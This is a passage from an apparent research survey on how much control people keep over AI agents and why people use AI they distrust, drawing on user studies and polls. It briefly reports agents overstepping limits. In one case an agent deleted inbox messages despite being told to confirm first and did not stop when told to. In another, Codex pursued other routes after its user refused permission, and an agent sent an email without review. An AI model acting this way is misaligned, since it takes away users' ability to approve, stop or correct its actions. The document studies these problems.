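But large decisions usually contain smaller questions that do have answers. A person considering a year abroad needs to know the visa rules, the rent and whether their qualifications will be recognized, and a mistake about any of these could ruin a well-considered plan. The hiker would also have been worse off with an AI that was wrong about the distances. Much of what people ask information agents to do is answer questions like these, and calibration remains a reasonable goal for that work.

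Benk and Sokol's alternative also requires trust. An agent that helps someone define their goals and options has more influence than one that answers a fixed question, because it can leave out an option before the person compares them. A sycophantic agent would be especially risky in this role, since it could present the user's first impulse as their considered goal. It would also be harder for users to find out how far to trust such help. Benk and Sokol propose judging a decision by how well its structure reflected the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable, but they acknowledge this is difficult and offer no measure comparable to the two error rates.

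## How much control do people need over an agent that acts for them?

A user can ignore an agent's bad advice, but an agent that books flights and sends emails may act before anyone notices its mistake. The user therefore needs a way to limit the agent, stop it or reverse its actions. All of these take time, which the user hoped to save by delegating. Designers have disagreed since the early 1990s about how much control people should keep.

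### Confidence thresholds and direct control

One early answer was to let the user decide how sure an agent had to be before it acted. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, describe agents built at the MIT Media Lab that learned to sort email and schedule meetings by watching their user. The agent remembered each situation and what the user did in it. When a new message arrived, it retrieved the most similar past cases, predicted an action from them and calculated its confidence:

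confidence = (1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) ÷ (*d*₂/*n*₂)) × *n*/*N*

Here *N* is the number of cases retrieved, and *n* is how many of them are close enough to count. The nearest case with the predicted action is at distance *d*₁, and *n*₁ is the number of close cases with that action. For cases where the user did something else, the corresponding distance and number are *d*₂ and *n*₂. Suppose the agent retrieves five cases, all close enough to count. The user archived four of the messages, the nearest at a distance of 0.4, and answered the fifth, at a distance of 0.8. The agent predicts archiving with a confidence of 1 − 0.1/0.8, or 0.875.

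The user set two confidence thresholds for each type of action. When the agent's confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and added the action to a report the user could read at any time. Users could set higher thresholds for actions that were hard to reverse, such as deleting a message.

The agent's confidence score is not a probability, so a threshold of 0.9 does not mean the agent will be right 90% of the time. Maes and Kozierok proposed showing users a graph of the agent's past predictions so they could set the threshold above the scores of most of its mistakes. They tested seven scheduling agents on several months' worth of meeting problems, and the agents had high confidence in most of their correct predictions and low confidence in nearly all the wrong ones. But the users were simulated, and the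 graph might not show a rare but serious kind of mistake until the agent had already made one.

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland preferred *direct manipulation*, in which people see what they are working on and change it themselves in quick, small, reversible steps. His FilmFinder showed about 1,500 films as dots on a chart, which users narrowed down with sliders. He and Maes debated the two approaches in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He thought people take responsibility for what a computer does if they can predict and control it, and that talk of intelligent agents encourages them to blame the machine. He added that operators of cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automation when they are unsure what it will do.

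Maes replied that people could not do everything themselves because they had too many tasks and the web was too large and disorderly. She added that they would not want to do some tasks even with a perfect interface. She compared delegation to leaving a car with a mechanic, where the owner gives up control over the details to save time. Her argument was easier to accept because she had chosen tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as recommending a web page. Mistakes are more serious when an agent buys plane tickets.

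Maes and Shneiderman had moved closer by the end. Maes said that agents need good interfaces and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software behind the screen as long as what users saw stayed predictable. Maes also said that users "must never feel out of control", a concern that Norman shared, though users can feel in control when they have little actual control.

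A decade later, *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008) studied test users of CALO, a complex office assistant that learned from its users. It identified eight themes that affected trust and concluded that explanations could address most of the users' concerns. This suggests that people wanted to understand the assistant at least as much as they wanted to direct it. Understanding an agent helps people decide when to step in, but explanations can't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

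### Six forms of control

Designers of current agents use six main forms of control, often in combination.

| Control | What the user has to do | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each action | Read and answer every request | The user stops reading |
| Automatic review by a model | Decide the cases that the model passes on | The model lets a harmful action through |
| Rules set in advance | Foresee what the agent might do | The rule is too broad or too narrow |
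| Activity log | Look through it afterwards | The harm has already happened |
| Undo | Notice the mistake in time | Some actions are irreversible |
| Interruption | Watch the agent work | The agent acts faster than the user |

Approval, automatic review and advance rules can prevent an action, while a log only lets the user find out what happened and undo what is still reversible. Automatic review takes less of the user's time than approving every action, but the user has to trust two models instead of one.

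These controls work only if software enforces them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was part of the model's input, and nothing outside the model restricted its access to the mailbox. Kasbah, one of Maes's later projects, set a firmer limit. Its agents sold second-hand goods, and a user might tell one to ask $12 for a CD and accept no less than $9. The user did not have to approve each offer, because the agent could not sell the CD for less than $9.

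Rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", are harder to enforce because software first has to work out which of an agent's tools can delete things. Yan built a system in which a language model classified tools from their descriptions. In a test of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. When it referred doubtful cases to the user, misses fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%.

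When a user refuses permission, an agent may also try another way to do the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a software practitioner who turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits. Sometimes the user wants the agent to try something else. A traveller who won't let an agent read their mailbox may be happy for it to ask for the hotel's name instead. But refusing a $900 fare does not mean agreeing to three separate $300 tickets. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

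### When an approval prompt is worth its cost

An approval prompt protects the user only if they catch the mistake, and it takes time even when there is no mistake. Let *q* be the chance that an action is harmful, *d* the chance that the user detects a harmful action, *L* the loss if the action goes ahead, and *c* the loss from time spent reading the request. The prompt is worthwhile when *q* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

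Suppose that 0.2% of an agent's purchases are wrong, each wrong purchase loses $500, and an attentive user catches 90% of them when asked to approve each purchase. Each approval prompt then saves an average of 0.002 × 0.9 × $500, or $0.90. If the user takes 40 seconds to read it and values their time at $30 an hour, the prompt costs $0.33, so it is worthwhile. But if the user has seen hundreds of harmless requests and now catches only 20% of the mistakes, the prompt saves just $0.20 and is no longer worth the time. The user must catch about 33% of the mistakes for the prompt to break even.

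| Situation | Average saving per prompt | Cost of reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive user | $0.90 | $0.33 |
| Tired user | $0.20 | $0.33 |
| Attentive user, but a refund limits the loss to $50 | $0.09 | $0.33 |
| Attentive user, 2% chance of a mistake | $9.00 | $0.33 |

In the third row, the approval prompt is unnecessary because the user can get a refund. An undo option can therefore replace approval for many actions, if the user notices mistakes before the refund period ends.

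The last row shows why it matters which actions trigger a prompt. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and only ten can go wrong, each with a 2% chance. Asking about those ten costs $3.33 and saves $90 if the user stays attentive. Asking about all 100 takes the user ten times as long and costs $33.33, but saves only $20 if the extra prompts mean the user catches just 20% of mistakes.

The same arithmetic suggests where to set a "do-it" threshold. Horvitz (1999) argued that an agent should compare the expected cost of acting with the cost of deferring to the user. If the agent's confidence were an accurate probability and the user caught every mistake when asked, the agent should act alone when the chance of a mistake times the loss is less than the cost of asking. If asking costs $0.33, the agent should be at least 93.3% sure before acting alone when a mistake would lose $5, and 99.93% sure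 when it would lose $500.

The calculation leaves out other effects of real prompts, such as people refusing actions they need. In Yan's experiment, one group had to approve every action and blocked about 6% of those their task required. If each wrong refusal cost $5 to fix, these refusals would add an average of about $0.29 to the cost of each prompt and raise the break-even detection rate from 33% to about 63%.

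Tired users also read faster, so each prompt takes less of their time. Two seconds spent clicking "allow" is worth less than two cents, so the prompt would be worthwhile even if it caught only 20% of mistakes. But the user, or the company that runs the agent, may treat the click as evidence of a proper review and remove other protections.

### Three permission systems compared

Yan tested how well people use these controls by having 113 Americans who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying a lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

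One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed eight and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

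| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Rules set in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of people with automatic review. The second difference was no longer statistically significant under a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but they did not reliably save time over 18 actions.

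Most of the rules left the decision for later, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the agent asked about overreach, they approved 66.8% of it, while people who were asked to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the same kinds of request. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in the rules group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

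The approval rates can't be compared fairly, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, which probably left more permissive people to answer them. But this cannot explain why the rules group as a whole allowed more overreach. For example, 19 of its 35 members let the agent read private messages, 17 by approving it and two through an "allow" rule, compared with 12 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action. Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

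The experiment does not show why people who had chosen "ask" were so willing to say yes. They may have felt that choosing it was already a precaution. The breadth of the categories does not fully explain why they were wary of firmer rules. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and ten chose "never". They did not know what the agent would attempt, so it was reasonable at the time to leave the decision open.

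Some of the approvals were probably sensible too. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not require it, even if the participant would have welcomed it. When the agent offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the people who were asked to approve every action allowed it, and many travellers might be grateful for the call. Letting the agent read bank transactions is harder to defend, but the simulation put no real account at risk. The results are therefore better evidence that "ask" rules leave the decision open than that participants made mistakes.

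### Approval fatigue

Professional users face many more prompts than Yan's participants did. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who used AI agents, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% believed that they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster.

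This is *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to requests as they see more of them. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. That figure could reflect either fatigue or careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of an agent's requests if 99% were harmless. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know how often people approve harmful requests, and whether they do so more often after seeing more prompts.

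The survey suggests that people are sensible about which requests they check closely. About three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, and 61.7% would never give it sensitive data. The respondents were describing their own habits, however, and may have overstated their caution. These habits resemble the less demanding policy in the arithmetic above, with the user doing the sorting. Software that sorted the requests first would save users effort.

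Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what people want. Some designers propose agents that learn from a user's earlier answers and stop asking about similar actions, much as Maes's agents learned from earlier behaviour. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone may have approved the same request fifty times from habit or because of a deadline. An agent that learned from those approvals would treat the user's inattention as standing permission. The agent could instead propose a narrow rule, such as always allowing messages to one colleague, and let the user confirm it.

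When Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners what they would like to change, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could access. But 42.1% sometimes skipped or shortened their review of the agent's reasoning because of limited time, fatigue or too much information, so they might not read a complete log either. A log that listed deletions, payments and unusual access first would take less effort to review.

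### Delegation regret

People may also object when an agent completes a task well but does not check with them first. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this *delegation regret*. They asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages, and to rate each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Perceived success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
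| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected in their comments. One had told it to send the email once it was written but still expected to read it and make the final decision.

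Students were content to let the agent check the assignment unsupervised, even though this task had higher stakes. Pochampally and colleagues infer that people want control more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. In this task, however, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check its choice before submitting anything. The comparison therefore shows that students cared who took the final step, but it can't separate the effects of irreversibility and visibility.

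The email was also the least successful of the five results, so some of the drop in trust could reflect disappointment with its quality. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and none had used OpenClaw before. Still, the students wanted to approve the email far more strongly than the result of any other task, and this matched what they wrote.

A smaller surprise came in the scheduling task, where eight students remarked that the agent had saved a file without telling them. Such a harmless action didn't need a prompt, and a short notice would probably have been enough. Sending a bad email to a professor, however, would have been embarrassing enough to justify spending 40 seconds reading the draft first. The study thus supports a preview before a few kinds of action and a record of the rest. When asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews and 13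 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used usage data to examine how people supervise Claude Code, which asks for approval of each action unless they change the settings. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, where the agent never asks permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

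Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have developed justified trust in the agent and better judgement about when it needs help. The reasons for interrupting offer some support for this interpretation. Anthropic's own model classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found that the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

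Habit could produce the same rise in auto-approval, since people who no longer read the prompts have little reason to keep them. In the interviews by Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. The increase in interruptions suggests that inattention isn't the whole explanation. But part of that increase may come from people who have switched off the prompts and now have to interrupt the agent to stop actions they would otherwise have refused at the prompt.

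A rough calculation suggests that greater use of auto-approval doesn't fully explain the rise in interruptions. Suppose that people interrupt at one fixed rate with approval prompts and another without them, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. For an increase in auto-approval from 20% to 40% of sessions to raise interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns by itself, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns with prompts and 21% without. A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more often than beginners in the same kind of session.

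The third possibility is selection. Anthropic compared people at different levels of experience, and people who dislike an agent tend to leave early. Suppose there are 100 new users, and 20 always use auto-approval while 80 never do. If ten of the 20 and 15 of the 80 are still there after 750 sessions, the share using auto-approval has risen from 20% to 40%, although nobody changed their behaviour. The most experienced users were certainly unusual. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

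Trust, habit and selection probably all contributed, but the published averages cannot show how much each did. A better test would follow the same people over time and record whether they kept the prompts for risky work and whether their interruptions prevented mistakes. If auto-approval rose equally for reading files and deleting them, habit would be the more likely explanation.

Anthropic also found that people were less involved in harder tasks. They were involved in some way in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks that customers ran on its models, but in only 67% of the actions in complex ones. As Anthropic points out, approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The agent can partly make up for this by asking questions itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, although this does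 not show that it asked at the right moments.

These users were mostly writing software, where they can usually test a change and restore the earlier version, so it is reasonable to let an agent run and correct it later. A traveller has less chance to interrupt, since an agent can send an email or buy a non-refundable ticket in a second. The software users' shift from approving actions to interrupting them is therefore weak evidence that travellers could safely do the same.

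### Having control and feeling in control

People may need very little control to accept an algorithm. In the 2018 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm that was usually better. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and the size of the permitted changes made little difference. Those who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process.

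Allowing small adjustments helped in that setting because it persuaded people to use the algorithm, which forecast better than they did. Tight limits may even have been useful, since they kept participants from spoiling its forecasts. But small adjustments can do almost nothing to correct a bad forecast. If an algorithm is wrong by 30 percentiles and the user may move its answer by two, the error will still be at least 28. If the algorithm were worse than the user's own judgement, the option to adjust it would encourage people to rely on it too much.

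Yan's participants reported a high degree of control under all three permission systems, with no reliable difference between them, although the people who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. Choosing the rules may have made people feel in control even when most of the rules only postponed the decision. A company that judged the three systems by how much control users felt would have had no basis for choosing between them.

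A more direct way to measure control is to have a test agent attempt something the user would not want, and record whether the user prevents it or reverses it in time. For example, a booking agent might propose the right hotel for the wrong week. If most users confirm the booking, they have little control over it, even if they can choose the colour of the itinerary and the order of the results. If they notice the mistake before the agent pays, or that evening when they can still cancel without charge, they have as much control as the task requires, even if the agent did everything else without asking.

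## Why do people use AI systems they say they do not trust?

People can find an agent useful without trusting it much if they can check its work or undo its actions. This may help explain why surveys find that more people use AI than trust it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. Of those surveyed, 66% used AI regularly and 72% accepted its use, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

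These figures use broad categories. "Regular" users included anyone who used AI at least every few months, and only 38% used it weekly or daily. Of the 72% who accepted AI, more than half did so only moderately. To measure trust, Gillespie and colleagues asked how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output, share information with it and trust it generally. They therefore measured something closer to the willingness to be vulnerable that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman described than to an attitude.

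The questions about use and trust also concerned different things. People reported how often they used any AI tool but rated their trust in only one of four applications, which the researchers assigned at random: generative AI such as ChatGPT, AI that helps doctors, AI that helps managers decide whom to hire or promote, or AI in general. Someone who writes emails with ChatGPT every day might therefore be counted as a user who distrusts AI because they do not want software to judge their job application. But this explains little of the gap, since only 44% were willing to trust generative AI. The share was highest for healthcare AI, at 52%, and lowest for AI used in hiring, at 42%.

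### How many users distrust AI?

The global percentages do not show how many people use AI without trusting it. Only 35% were unwilling to trust it, and another 19% were neither willing nor unwilling. Nearly all of the unwilling could be among the 34% who rarely or never used AI, so the share who used it regularly but were unwilling to trust it could be anywhere from 1% to 35%.

In November 2025, the research organisation NORC asked 1,090 US adults how often they used AI in their personal lives and how much they trusted the information it provides (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). The last column below multiplies each group's size by the share of that group with little or no trust.

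| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Trusted AI's information "some" or "a lot" | Had little or no trust, as a share of all adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 4% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 4% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 11% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 30% |

About a fifth of American adults, or roughly a third of AI users, used AI without trusting its information much. Most of them used it only occasionally, and only about 4% of adults used AI with no trust in it at all. Around 60% of those who distrusted AI's information never used it in their personal lives.

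People who trust AI are much more likely to use it, and many of those who tell pollsters they distrust it do stay away. This makes the puzzle smaller than it appears from the headlines, but it doesn't explain why a large minority of users have little trust in the AI they use.

### Countries and changes over time

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, people in emerging economies trusted and used AI more than people in advanced economies. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Use exceeded trust by similar amounts in the two groups, 23 and 19 percentage points. Finland had the lowest trust, at 25%, but 55% of Finns used AI regularly. In Nigeria, 79% were willing to trust AI and 92% used it. Hungary was an exception, since slightly more people were willing to trust AI than used it regularly.

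Some of the difference between rich and poor countries may come from who answers online surveys, because respondents in emerging economies tend to be younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. The differences remained after Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, but no adjustment can show what people who are not online think. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several surveys, also found more scepticism in North America and Europe than in Southeast Asia.

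Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Over the next two years, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Among the public, willingness to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who felt worried about them rose from 49% to 62%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people became more cautious as they used AI and encountered its errors.

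In the published country figures, trust generally fell less, or rose, where use grew more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if this were the main reason. In the United States, use at work rose from 37% to 66%, the largest increase, and average trust rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.2. In Japan, use rose only from 49% to 51%, and trust fell from 4.2 to 3.6, the largest drop. Across the 17 countries, the correlation between the change in use and the change in trust is about 0.75, or about 0.6 without the United States and Japan.

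The comparison is rough because it covers only 17 countries, each survey questioned different people, and AI use had little room to grow in India and China, where 89% of employees already used it in 2022. Still, it gives reason to doubt that trust declined mainly because people experienced AI's mistakes themselves. They may also have heard about those mistakes from others, or begun to worry about their jobs.

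### Trust in a tool, a company or a technology

More recent American surveys show how much the answers depend on what people are judging. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), produced with Bentley University, concerns businesses that use AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns AI's expected effect on the country and does not measure trust. YouGov asked about AI as a whole in February (YouGov, 2026) and about particular tasks in a poll that began at the end of March (YouGov, 2026).

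| Survey | What people judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NORC, November 2025 | Information from AI | 50% trusted it "some" or "a lot" |
| YouGov, February 2026 | AI in general | 35% trusted it at least a fair amount |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI making unbiased decisions | 32% trusted it at least a fair amount |
| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses using AI responsibly | 27% trusted them "some" or "a lot" |
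| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI making ethical decisions | 23% trusted it at least a fair amount |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 18% expected a positive effect, 39% a negative one |

Someone could answer the first question favourably and all the others unfavourably without contradicting themselves. For example, a traveller might believe an assistant about train times, doubt that the company behind it will protect their data, and expect AI to put other people out of work.

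Whether trust appears to be rising or falling also depends on what a survey asks. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, though 52% thought it did equal amounts of both. Trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 31% to 27%, which is still above its level in 2023 and 2024. But when Morning Consult asked about named products for its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), it found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen in nearly every country it tracked. In Japan, where Gillespie and colleagues had found so little trust in AI, both products gained users as well as trust. People may be growing more comfortable with the chatbot they know while becoming more worried about AI in general.

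Use has mostly grown, though not everywhere or for every purpose. According to the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), the share of people in six countries who used generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% in a year. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in the institute's Digital News Report for 2026, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026). Press Gazette (2026) reports that weekly use for news did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States.

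News is one of the few subjects on which a survey has asked only users about trust. Of the people who actively used chatbots for news, 44% trusted AI-generated news. The others used a source they did not say they trusted, and they did not usually check it, since only 4% regularly clicked through to the original articles.

### Models of acceptance

Researchers studied why people adopt software long before they studied whether people trust it. In 1989, the information systems researcher Fred Davis proposed the *technology acceptance model*, which explains adoption through two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how strongly a person believes a system would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is how strongly they believe using it would be free of effort. Both make people more willing to use the system, and ease of use also makes it seem more useful.

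Davis tested his measures of these beliefs on 152 users of office programs such as email and a text editor. In the first of his two studies, usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people used a program, and ease of use at 0.45. People will put up with an awkward program if it does something they need, but ease of use does little to attract them to one that doesn't.

In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh, Davis and two colleagues combined this model with seven others into the *unified theory of acceptance and use of technology*, or UTAUT. It has four main factors:

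- **Performance expectancy** is close to Davis's usefulness.
- **Effort expectancy** is close to his ease of use.
- **Social influence** is how far people believe that others who matter to them think they should use the system.
- **Facilitating conditions** are the equipment, access and support that make use possible.

Neither model includes trust among its main factors, so both can account for use without trust. A chatbot is useful, accepts plain language and is free to try, and a person's manager may expect them to use it. Leaving out trust made sense for a text editor, because a writer can see whether the right word has appeared on the screen, but it makes less sense for an agent that reads a mailbox and makes purchases out of the user's sight.

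Andrew Patrick, a psychologist at Canada's National Research Council, described a model of how people come to accept software agents in a 2002 article on trustworthy agents. In the model, trust makes people more likely to accept an agent and perceived risk makes them less likely to. Trust and perceived risk have partly different sources. Trust grows with experience, predictable performance and good information about what the agent is doing. Perceived risk depends on factors such as how much personal information the agent needs, how much autonomy it has and what alternatives the user has.

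Distinguishing trust from risk helps to explain the survey results. People can accept an agent they barely trust if they see little risk in using it, and refuse one they trust a good deal if a mistake would be disastrous. A designer can therefore increase acceptance by making the agent more dependable or by reducing the harm a mistake could cause, for instance with a spending limit.

### What predicts trust and acceptance?

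Gillespie and colleagues tested a model with similar parts on their data from 47 countries. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once and allows for measurement error. Four factors predict trust, and together with trust they also predict acceptance. The first is *institutional confidence*, which combines the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence that companies, governments and other bodies will use it in the public interest. The other three are the benefits people expect from AI, their AI literacy, and the risks they perceive.

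The coefficients are in standard deviations. If other factors are equal, a person with one standard deviation more institutional confidence has 0.62 standard deviations more trust. Each standard deviation of trust is associated with 0.43 standard deviations more acceptance. Institutional confidence therefore has an indirect effect on acceptance of 0.62 × 0.43, or 0.27. Its direct effect is 0.17, so the total is 0.44.

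| Factor | Effect on trust | Effect on acceptance through trust | Direct effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institutional confidence | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risk | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

About 60% of the effect of institutional confidence on approval of AI passes through trust, compared with only about 30% of the effect of expected benefits. In this model, people who expect AI to be useful tend to approve of it whether or not they trust it, which fits the idea that usefulness can partly replace trust.

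The tiny effect of perceived risk can be reconciled with Patrick because the two concern different risks. Patrick meant the harm that users expect from relying on an agent themselves. Gillespie and colleagues asked how concerned people were about AI's effects in general, including job losses and misinformation. About four in five people had such concerns. A worry this common cannot explain much of the difference between people who accept AI and people who don't, even if it makes both groups more cautious.

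The model also predicts whether people accept AI, not whether they use it. Trust correlated at 0.70 with acceptance but only 0.48 with how often people used AI. Squaring these figures shows that differences in trust account for about half of the variation in acceptance and less than a quarter of the variation in use. Factors other than trust must therefore explain much of why people use AI.

### Why one survey cannot show causes

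Gillespie and colleagues call the four factors "drivers" of trust, but they warn readers not to infer causes from their data. They questioned each person only once, so the direction of each arrow in their model comes from theory. Suppose institutional confidence and trust have a correlation of 0.5. Three models would fit the data equally well: one in which confidence has an effect of 0.5 on trust, one in which trust has an effect of 0.5 on confidence, and one in which a generally trusting personality has an effect of 0.71 on each (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5).

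These correlations have several plausible explanations. People who believe that the law keeps AI safe may trust it more. People who like their chatbot may conclude that somebody must be regulating it properly, particularly as most respondents did not know of any laws that applied to AI. Others may trust companies, governments and machines alike. Because the data pool several countries, some of the correlations may also reflect differences between them, including how readily people agree with survey statements. Nigerians and Indians gave more favourable answers than Finns to almost every question.

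The changes between 2022 and 2024 provide a partial check. In the 17 countries, willingness to rely on AI fell, but average belief in the adequacy of safeguards stayed at 4.0 out of 7 and self-rated knowledge of AI stayed at 2.6 out of 5, so neither could have caused the fall. The belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks declined from 4.4 to 4.1, which makes it a more likely cause, though a fall in trust could also have made the benefits look smaller.

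AI literacy looks even weaker as a way to increase trust. Gallup found that Americans of all ages became more familiar with AI between 2024 and 2026, yet the share of adults under 30 who thought it did more harm than good rose from 27% to 47%. An employer could provide better evidence by training a random half of its staff and then comparing how much each half trusted and used AI.

### Benefits that outweigh doubts

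One explanation is that AI helps people enough that they put up with its faults. In the global survey, 65% of respondents thought AI systems provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought they were safe and ethically sound. Among respondents who had experience with the application they were judging, 73% had experienced or observed benefits from it.

Employees who avoid AI also cite its lack of usefulness more often than distrust. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees why they never used AI at work, 58% said it was not helpful or required for their job. Only 12% said they did not trust it, although the figure was between 15% and 20% in several rich countries, including the United States and Australia. Davis's model predicts this pattern. However, people who see no use for a tool have little reason to consider whether they would trust it.

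In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, collected diaries, visited participants at home and at work, and interviewed them more than once. Participants often said that AI had made them more capable by speeding up their work, ordering their thoughts or helping them deal with other people, and these gains mattered more to them than its errors.

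A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she credited it with much larger improvements in her life, including helping her leave a cult. A medical student laughed off a made-up figure in a chatbot's investment advice, saying, "It isn't supposed to be reliable." He added that the chatbot could not break his trust because he had never trusted it.

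Such cases show that people can keep using a system after serious failures, but not how common this is. Beacock and colleagues recruited daily users, so their study left out anyone who had given up on AI after a bad mistake. The participants also estimated the gains themselves, and some feared that AI was eroding their skills.

In the larger data, too, AI use is linked to trust as well as benefits. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and how often people use AI, slightly higher than the 0.40 to 0.41 for benefits. Usefulness explains why some people use AI despite their doubts, but across the population those doubts still seem to reduce use.

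### Low stakes

How much trust a person needs in an assistant depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant is right, *B* the benefit of a right answer and *L* the loss from a wrong one. If the only alternative is to do without an answer, asking is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*).

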